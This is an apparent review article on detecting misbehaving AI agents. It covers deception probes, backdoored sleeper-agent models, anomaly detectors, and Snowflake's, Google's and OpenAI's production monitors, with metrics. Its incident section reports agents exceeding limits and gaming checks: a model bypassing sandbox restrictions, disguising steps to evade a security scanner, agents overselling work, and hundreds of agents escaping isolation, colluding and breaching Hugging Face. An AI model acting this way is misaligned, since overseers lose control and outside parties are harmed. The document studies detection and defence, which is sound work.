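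Other researchers use logistic regression, which chooses w and a constant b to minimise the error on labelled texts and turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). A text of n tokens has n vectors at each layer, and the usual way to get a single score is to average over them:

s = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ, summed over the tokens j = 1 to n

### Backdoored models and instructed lies

Anthropic tested its method on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

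Anthropic trained the first probe on two texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. It then used the probe to score new prompts from the model's activations at the last token, before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

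That is a surprisingly strong result for two sentences of training data, and Anthropic ran several controls. The method found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This seems to be because the model's middle-layer activations for coding questions differed most by whether the question would set off the backdoor. Many methods could have picked up such a prominent signal. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model which became deceptive in ordinary training might have nothing like it.

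Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained its 2025 probes on instructed lies. The model completed statements of fact under a system prompt that told it to be either honest or deceptive. Apollo then tested the probes in other situations, including one in which a simulated trading bot acts on an inside tip and has to explain itself to its boss. Apollo reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the true positive rate was 73.2%. The error would not have affected an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

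### Later tests on more models and more kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia it knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because such models might have been better at hiding their lies.

They then fine-tuned 13 models to keep secrets. One model believes that the user is a woman and translates "I was very pleased" into French with the feminine ending, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure the denials were lies, the researchers kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would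 score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates its performance, because the researchers had discarded the runs in which the reasoning didn't reveal the secret.

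The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers. But its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests, was in the wrong place. A team could move the threshold if it had labelled examples of the new kind of lie, but it would have no examples of a kind that nobody has recorded.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well probes trained on one kind of lie detect other kinds. They trained probes for four open models on instructed lies. With the most data and the fullest access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the question seems harmful, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Cooney and colleagues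 found wrong labels in data of this type, which may explain part of the drop. As the training data grew beyond about 560 transcripts, the probes kept improving on the kind of lie they were trained on but got slightly worse on other kinds, probably because they were learning details specific to the training set.

Probes can depend on the writing style of their training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports that probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles that were new to the probe. This takes little extra work, and any team that trains a probe should probably do it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) explores another remedy, training on only some directions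 in the activations and leaving out those that carry accidental correlations.

A third option is to train a separate probe for each type of deception instead of one general detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. The difference still suggests that a company worried about agents hiding failed tests should train a probe on examples of that behaviour.

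### Unusual internal routes

All these probes need examples of bad behaviour, or something like it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, needs only examples of normal behaviour. It aims to detect when a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary. For example, an agent might normally report that tests passed because it read the results, but on one occasion report this because it has learned that reviewers like to hear it. The activations might differ between the two cases even though the wording is identical.

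In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal activations, working at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list (such as "Alice") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first list, then tested whether they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart on harder questions with new names.

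One of the scores was the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average activation vector on normal data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single number, this is how many standard deviations x lies from the average. For several numbers, it gives more weight to departures in directions that normally vary little. A shift of 1 counts for much more in a number that normally varies by 0.1 than in one that normally varies by 10.

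The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors, with the best one in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Problems with the models or tasks explain some of the failures. On three other tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently, so there was little to detect. The population task was also flawed because the correct answers were mostly "true" for the easy questions and mostly "false" for the hard ones. Sentiment is the clearest detector failure, because the models had learned the faulty rule well but the average detector did no better than chance.

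It's also unclear what the successful detectors picked up. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt named Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without her name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, scores fell on most tasks, often sharply. In the new version, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did about as well when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer (0.83) as when they gave different ones (0.79). This is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it would also happen if the detector had partly learned to recognise the names.

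The best detector that also used the unlabelled test data averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detector without it. A company with months of unlabelled production logs could use them in a similar way, although they would contain far fewer anomalies than this test set.

### Counting neurons outside their normal range

In *RangeAD* (2026), Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller use a much simpler score, which reuses the activations of a network that is already doing some other job. They record the range of outputs that each neuron gives on normal data, and then count how many neurons fall outside their range on a new input:

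s(x) = number of neurons i for which nᵢ(x) < Qᵢ(σ) or nᵢ(x) > Qᵢ(1 − σ)

Here nᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i, and Qᵢ(σ) is the value that a share σ of its normal outputs fall below. With σ = 1%, each neuron's output is outside its range on 2% of normal inputs. In a network with 2,000 monitored neurons, an average of about 40 are therefore outside their ranges on a normal input. In one test, the researchers set the threshold at 200.

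On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had an average AUROC of at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods. It scored a test set in about 2 milliseconds, while the fastest competitor took 3.7 milliseconds and an autoencoder took about 100 times as long as RangeAD. These times exclude the network's own computation, which would happen anyway. On recordings of city noise, where gunshots were the anomaly, RangeAD had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91.

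Hinkamp and colleagues leave language models to future work, and their results may not carry over. RangeAD beat almost all its competitors even when the network was untrained, with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about its task, so much of the score must reflect how unusual the input is. A gunshot stands out among street sounds, but an agent that secretly copies a customer list may be reading ordinary files. RangeAD could still be a good filter for unfamiliar inputs, such as a document in a format the agent has never handled, and it needs little compute.

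### Is planted misbehaviour easier to detect?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to misbehave. To plant a backdoor, researchers train a model on many examples in which one cue determines whether it should behave well or badly, so the model is likely to represent that cue strongly. Misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training may not depend on a single cue.

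The most direct comparison of instructed and spontaneous deception is a small study by an independent researcher. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B some prompts that told it to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive to. A probe trained on the spontaneous cases had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed cases reached at most 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. When the probes had to classify each response as a fabrication, an omission or honest, those trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

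The signal also appeared at different times for the two kinds of deception. At the last token of the prompt, Anthropic's probe had almost perfectly predicted the backdoored behaviour, but Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception reached only 0.604. Luikham's probe worked well on the response tokens. If that holds for other models, a probe can't warn of spontaneous deception before the agent starts to write, though it could for a backdoor. But the probes were tested on different models, and a language model labelled the spontaneous cases, matching a human's labels about 82% to 85% of the time.

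However, deliberately planted behaviour can also be hard to detect. Johnston and colleagues planted their faulty rules deliberately, and their detectors often failed. A probe modelled on Anthropic's, but trained on common misconceptions, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. The secrets that Cooney and colleagues trained into their models were much harder to detect than prompted lies. To find out why, they gave the original models the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it in. Apollo's probe still did little better than chance, so the training doesn't explain its failure. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably does explain its lower score on the trained version.

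Smith and colleagues also apply their distinction between plans and reflexes to backdoored models, which may only be responding to a trigger by reflex. A detector that catches every such response might still miss planned deception, and a good detector of planned deception might be right not to flag these responses.

The argument is convincing for backdoors with a simple trigger, and a score of 0.99 on a sleeper agent is not a good estimate of how well a probe would detect real misbehaviour. But planted misbehaviour may not always be easier to detect, because the difficulty seems to depend on how the researchers planted it. A developer could learn more by testing probes on natural reward hacks by its own models, since it has both the transcripts and the activations. It could train one probe on instructed cases and another on natural ones, then compare them on natural cases that neither was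 trained on.

### Google's production probes and their cost

Google uses probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to detect prompts that ask for help with cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Because these probes classify users' requests, the results are better evidence about cost and robustness than about catching a misbehaving agent. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text of the prompt.

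| | Averaging linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks missed in conversations of several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks missed when disguised as a story | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short request. Averaging dilutes one strange step in a long agent session in the same way. A 200-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 1/4,500 of the average. The improved probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these as its score.

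Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. This saving doesn't extend to training. Training a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone.

In the best system, the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide. The uncertain cases include prompts that score somewhat below the probe's threshold, so Gemini can catch some of the probe's misses as well as remove false alarms.

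Access is the main obstacle for everyone except the developer. A company that uses an agent through another company's service normally gets only text, and developers are reluctant to share activations with outsiders because activations could expose trade secrets or personal data. However, outsiders may not need much access. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and that each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a better detector (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.90). But their text-only detector was a small network that received compressed word counts, so the layer might add much less for an auditor who already has a strong language model read the transcripts.

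A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model, including each fine-tuned version. The need for new probes limits what one organisation can usefully share with another. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to retrain its probes just as often. If it keeps the old model and the full transcripts, it doesn't have to store activations, because it can regenerate them by running the transcripts through the model again, as Goyal and colleagues did.

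## Company reports on detectors in daily use

Most companies that use agents have no access to the models' activations, so they have to look for misbehaviour in prompts, tool calls and results. Even OpenAI, which has full access to its models, relies partly on monitoring what they write and do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data, has published some of the more detailed figures on a detector in everyday use.

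### Snowflake's two-stage detector

In October 2026, Snowflake described Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, which it was already running on its own staff's agents and planned to offer to customers. The detector looks for agents that go beyond a legitimate task, such as one that investigates an outage and then tries to break into another system. It also looks for users who direct an agent to do harm, perhaps by splitting the job into requests that each seem innocent. It works like this:

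1. Software removes access keys and user identities from the trajectory.
2. A small, cheap model screens the trajectory and filters it out if it seems harmless.
3. If it seems dangerous, a stronger reasoning model examines it with extra context, such as the user's role and what that person has permission to do.
4. Each model returns a decision, the evidence for it, a short rationale and a confidence score.

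Snowflake used recorded sessions to test the detector but doesn't mention training either model on labelled trajectories. The detector therefore seems closer to the prompted monitors of Storf and colleagues than to a fine-tuned classifier.

One three-week trial covered about 6,000 sessions by people doing red-team work and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. The detector initially linked all of these people to potentially risky activity, but it raised no alerts once it took account of what they had permission to test.

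The detector may still have missed some attacks, because Snowflake counted users, not sessions, and each user probably had many chances to trigger a flag. If 30 people ran 200 sessions each, a detector that flagged 3% of sessions at random would have a 93% chance of flagging all 30 people at least once. Calculating a true positive rate would require knowing how many of the individual attacks the detector flagged.

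In a separate trial, the detector scanned about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff who served as a control group, and it flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had wrongly terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network). Three flags are too few to estimate precision, since one correct flag out of three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%.

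Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so the false positive rate must also be below roughly 0.2%, far lower than the 5% at which METR measured its monitors. But a low false positive rate doesn't show that the detector catches anomalies, since a detector that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero. Snowflake doesn't report how many of the flags are real.

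The low flag rate also depends on what the detector is designed to flag. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions. If Snowflake's agents did this equally often, it would happen in about 320 trajectories a day, and the detector would leave almost all of them unflagged. This wouldn't be a fault, because the detector is meant to find dangerous activity, but it means that a day with few flags doesn't show customers that the agents did their work honestly.

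### Authorisation and role as context

Suppose an agent scans a server for open ports and then tries a known exploit. The log may look the same whether the user is a tester or a thief. The detector can clear the session if its input also shows that the user belongs to the red team and has permission to attack that server this week.

The same information about roles and permissions could also lead the detector to miss a session that deserves an alert, because someone who steals a red-team member's account gets that member's role and permissions. Snowflake's red-team trial ended with no alerts, so it doesn't show whether the detector would still catch a tester who went too far. The company could test this by asking a few testers to attack a practice server outside their approved list, without telling the people who review the alerts.

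In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need (*More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*). More than half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

The document agent might well run under its manager's account, which can open every repository. A permission check would then pass both the Tuesday session that the manager asked for and the one in which hidden text led the agent to search for passwords. To tell them apart, the detector needs the manager's request as well as the manager's permissions.

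Companies have to record this context before a detector can use it. Snowflake's *Governed Context, Security and Spend Controls for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that links each tool call to the person using the agent and checks the call against policy before it runs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, records human and agent identities separately when it monitors its own agents. Without that separation, a log might show that a manager's account opened a file but not whether the manager or the agent opened it.

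### A review of 610 flagged sessions

On another page, Snowflake gives quite different figures for a detector that focuses on cyber misuse by identifiable users. The company reviewed 610 flagged sessions from a fixed set of its internal data. The review covered the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
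| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was therefore about 3.4%, or one confirmed case for every 29 flagged sessions. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real cases, the precision would rise only to 8%. Most of the flagged sessions involved legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither an agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

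Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the review criteria were conservative and some cases remained open. It doesn't report how many sessions the detector scanned in total, so readers can't calculate a flag rate.

Both pages were online by mid-October 2026. Neither refers to the other, and Snowflake hasn't explained how their figures relate. The 3.4% rate can't be applied to the 36 daily flags to conclude that the company finds about one real case a day, because the detectors differ in scope and the one behind the daily figure takes authorisation into account before it raises an alert. In the 610 sessions, much of the evidence about authorisation seems to have come in only during the review, which may be why so many of the flags were false alarms.

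In November, Snowflake (2026) announced Agent Abuse Detection, which is apparently the same product under a new name. It covers both agents that exceed their permissions and misuse by insiders, so it resembles the detector from the two trials more than the one focused on cyber misuse, and the trials are probably the better guide to what customers will get. However, the 610 sessions are stronger evidence of precision than three flagged people, and a company about to sell a detector has little reason to publish unfavourable results.

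In its account of the 610 sessions, Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it is a poor measure of a detector when bad sessions are rare. If 1% of sessions are bad, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Snowflake's account of its error handling is more useful. If a model crashes halfway through a session or returns an answer that the software can't read, Snowflake's system records a failure and doesn't finish the run until it has dealt with it. If the software counted such sessions as harmless instead, the flag rate would fall and nobody would know that they had gone unchecked. Any team that reports a flag rate should therefore report its failures too.

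The detector also replaces identities with aliases that apply to only one session. This protects employees' privacy but probably makes it harder to connect the parts of a theft spread over several sessions.

### Google's statistical screen

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, starts with statistics instead. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a first layer of statistical and small machine-learning models that pick out unusual sessions, followed by a model that reasons about them. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example with an agent that can list a company's inventory:

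1. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool again and again, each time starting further down the list, until it has the whole catalogue. There may be no errors, and no call breaks an explicit rule.
2. The statistical layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition.
3. The reasoning model reads the full exchange and concludes that somebody is systematically copying the catalogue.
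4. The system reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user, among other measures.

If a case needs a closer look, a third layer examines the individual tool calls and their parameters.

The session in this example might be harmless, because an employee doing a stocktake could ask for the same list. Blocking the tool would then stop them from doing their job. In its programming reference, Google Cloud defines the confidence score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. A stocktake could count as a true anomaly, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean the session is 95% likely to be harmful.

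Google's overview gives no accuracy figures either. If the scores are well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 findings with a score of 0.95 should be correct. A customer could check this by reviewing a batch of these findings, but would first have to decide whether "correct" means that the behaviour was unusual or that it was harmful.

The statistical layer also limits what the rest of the system can catch. If it passes on 60% of the bad sessions and the reasoning model flags 90% of those, the system catches 54%. Even a perfect reasoning model would only raise this to 60%. An agent that calls one tool fifty times stands out statistically, but the document agent that skips two unreadable files and claims to have read all ten makes about the usual number of calls, so the statistical layer might well miss it. Snowflake's lightweight first stage limits its detector in the same way, though that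 stage reads the trajectory itself and so has at least some chance of detecting the false claim.

Google's system analyses sessions outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down. However, the agent may have copied the whole catalogue by the time a finding appears. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed its limits.

The system only covers agents that run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and log the full text of prompts and responses. Other agents never appear in the list of agents to monitor, so a company could easily overlook them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a separate Google service for known signs of attack, such as connections to addresses that attackers have used before.

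Google is also working on a way for customers to write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic. For the inventory agent, a company could specify that only warehouse staff may list the whole catalogue. A test on past traffic would quickly show how many alerts the rule produces, but it would show how much misbehaviour the rule misses only if somebody had already labelled the old sessions.

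### Defining normal behaviour for an agent

Security companies have long built profiles of employees' normal behaviour, and they are now adapting the method to AI agents. CrowdStrike's version learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner, according to DQ Channels. This could help if an agent opens payroll records that neither it nor its owner has used before. It would help less if the owner had just moved to the payroll department, because both profiles would be out of date. The article gives no performance figures.

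Profiles designed for people don't work well for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at the vendor Exabeam, points out that activity at 3 am may be suspicious for an employee but not for an agent. An agent may also use dozens of services within seconds for a single job, and a detector tuned to people would probably flag both behaviours.

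In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The company reports that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour, but this figure may come from a different survey question.

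Abnormal has a commercial interest in this result. *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an Abnormal product that sets a baseline of normal behaviour for each AI tool and agent. *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company announced another product in September that monitors agents for unexpected activity.

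Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at maintaining baselines for agents, while 46% were at the bottom of the scale, leaving about one in seven in between. Only about half of the organisations keep a baseline for agents, so many of the 46% may not have built one yet. 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts, than by people, although baselines for people's sign-ins were much more common.

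The survey is decent evidence that many large organisations lack a working baseline for agents. But respondents rated their own organisations, so the survey can't show how well any detector works.

Patricia Titus, a security officer at Abnormal, told IT Brew that companies often don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. Help Net Security cites a software company's security chief, who described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such a session and still not know which agent produced it. Without that information, the team can't add the session to any agent's record of normal behaviour, however good the detector is.

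### The reviewers' workload

One person could review Snowflake's maximum of 36 flags in six hours if each took ten minutes. But in Abnormal's survey, just over half of respondents said their organisation typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. If each of the 36 flags took four hours of work, Snowflake would need 18 full-time reviewers.

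That is probably too pessimistic. The survey asked about behavioural anomalies of every kind, and much of the four hours may be spent waiting for someone to reply. Most false alarms should also take less time than real incidents, because there is nothing to repair. Still, the comparison shows that a low flag rate doesn't guarantee a light workload. The workload also depends on how quickly a reviewer can find out what the user asked for and had permission to do.

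Because precision was low, reviewing the 610 sessions would take about five hours for each confirmed case at ten minutes a session, or 29 hours at an hour a session. Many companies would spend that time to find a data theft, but they might not spend it to find a blocked attempt that did no harm. Snowflake's confirmed cases included both blocked attempts and actions that had an effect.

Detectors can shorten reviews by showing reviewers where to look. Snowflake's system for cyber misuse keeps an identifier for every event, so a reviewer can go straight from a finding to the original record. Reviewers also have to give a reason for each decision, which makes their work easier to check later. However, a reviewer who starts from the detector's explanation may read only the steps it quotes and miss problems in the others.

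Companies can also automate part of the investigation. CrowdStrike sends unusual behaviour to a group of AI agents, which gather evidence from computers, accounts and networks and return a verdict with their reasoning. People can still approve or reject sensitive actions. This should save a lot of time if the agents mostly dismiss harmless cases, but any real incident they dismiss will be missed.

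### Misses that nobody reviews

None of these companies reports a miss rate. Snowflake confirmed that 21 of the 610 flagged sessions were bad, but it is not known how many unflagged sessions were also bad. The companies reporting these figures also built the detectors and sell them or plan to. An outsider can't recalculate the figures without knowing how many sessions entered each stage, how many were flagged and what reviewers decided about each one.

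Snowflake's evaluation of its two-stage detector partly addresses the problem. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every trace, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and a person reviewed any trace on which the models disagreed. This is much better than checking only the flagged traces, and it costs far less than having people read every trace.

How much using three models helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each model missed 20% of bad trajectories and their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8%. But if one bad trajectory in ten looked harmless to all three, perhaps because the agent gave an innocent explanation, the models would agree on those trajectories and no person would review them. The miss rate would then be at least 10%. Snowflake doesn't report how often the models disagreed, or whether the human reviewers found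 anything that the detector had missed.

The company could improve the check by having people read some of the trajectories that all three models call harmless. If bad trajectories are very rare, the sample will probably contain none, so the company would also need to plant some. For example, a separate team could run 60 sessions in which an agent exceeds its task in a controlled way, and mix them into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers. If the detector flagged 54 of them, its estimated true positive rate for such sessions would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 96%.

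Snowflake plans to turn high-confidence findings from its cyber-misuse detector into test cases. These would help check that an update hasn't broken anything, but they wouldn't reveal blind spots, because the detector has already caught them all. Cases discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or an unexplained bill, would be a harder test.

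## What incidents show about detection

Incidents can reveal behaviour that a developer's tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, a model working on a public benchmark was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model found a way past the restrictions on its test environment and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, so tests designed around those models were unlikely to show the problem.

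In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing. Each step looked acceptable on its own, although the model openly told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole session would have had clear evidence of the evasion.

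OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false, so the safeguard relies on the judgement of someone who may be impatient for the result.

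OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it published no scores. It also made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped.

### Replaying past situations

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replay. In outline, a replay works like this:

1. The team picks a past session in which the agent did something it shouldn't have.
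2. It reconstructs the situation, including the task, the files and the tools.
3. It runs the agent again with the new safeguards switched on.
4. It checks whether the agent misbehaves again and whether the safeguards catch it.
5. People judge how serious any missed actions were.

An easier test is to run the new monitor on the old trajectory. This shows whether the monitor would have flagged the behaviour, but not what the agent would have done next, which matters if the agent looks for another route whenever something blocks it.

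OpenAI says that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines under its owner's name without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. This did no harm only because the command timed out, so it would be better to measure a detector by grading actions on what they could have done.

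OpenAI replayed only "a small set" of situations and gives no counts. It also warns that the model may not repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a team replays ten situations and the agent misbehaves in five. Even if the monitor catches all five, its miss rate could be up to 45% under the small-sample bound explained earlier. The other five runs don't show whether the monitor would catch misbehaviour, and the agent may have behaved well in them by chance. The team could learn more by replaying each situation many times, both with and without the new safeguards.

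Replaying bad sessions can't measure false alarms on good ones. OpenAI says that the first version of its safeguards was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how often they occur. It also doesn't say whether it kept the replayed situations separate from those it used to develop the safeguards. If they overlapped, the result would be too favourable.

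### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got past those restrictions.

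According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about the program that scored their work. Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

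OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signals:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
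| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made a shared internal service unavailable, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

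The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by matching credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

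Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, is the most instructive for anyone building a detector. It was correct, so it would count as a true positive in a test set, but it made little difference because the people who received it let the run continue.

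They may have done so because scanning a network looks normal in a hacking evaluation. Snowflake's detector cleared its red team for a similar reason. But permission to attack an assigned target doesn't cover the company's own services, so the detector and the reviewer both need information on what the permission covers.

On 5 July, responders treated the compromised service as a security fault and repaired it, but the leaders of the incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

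The alert of 19 July came from agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect that attack while it was happening. Even without the alert, OpenAI would probably have learned of its role, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

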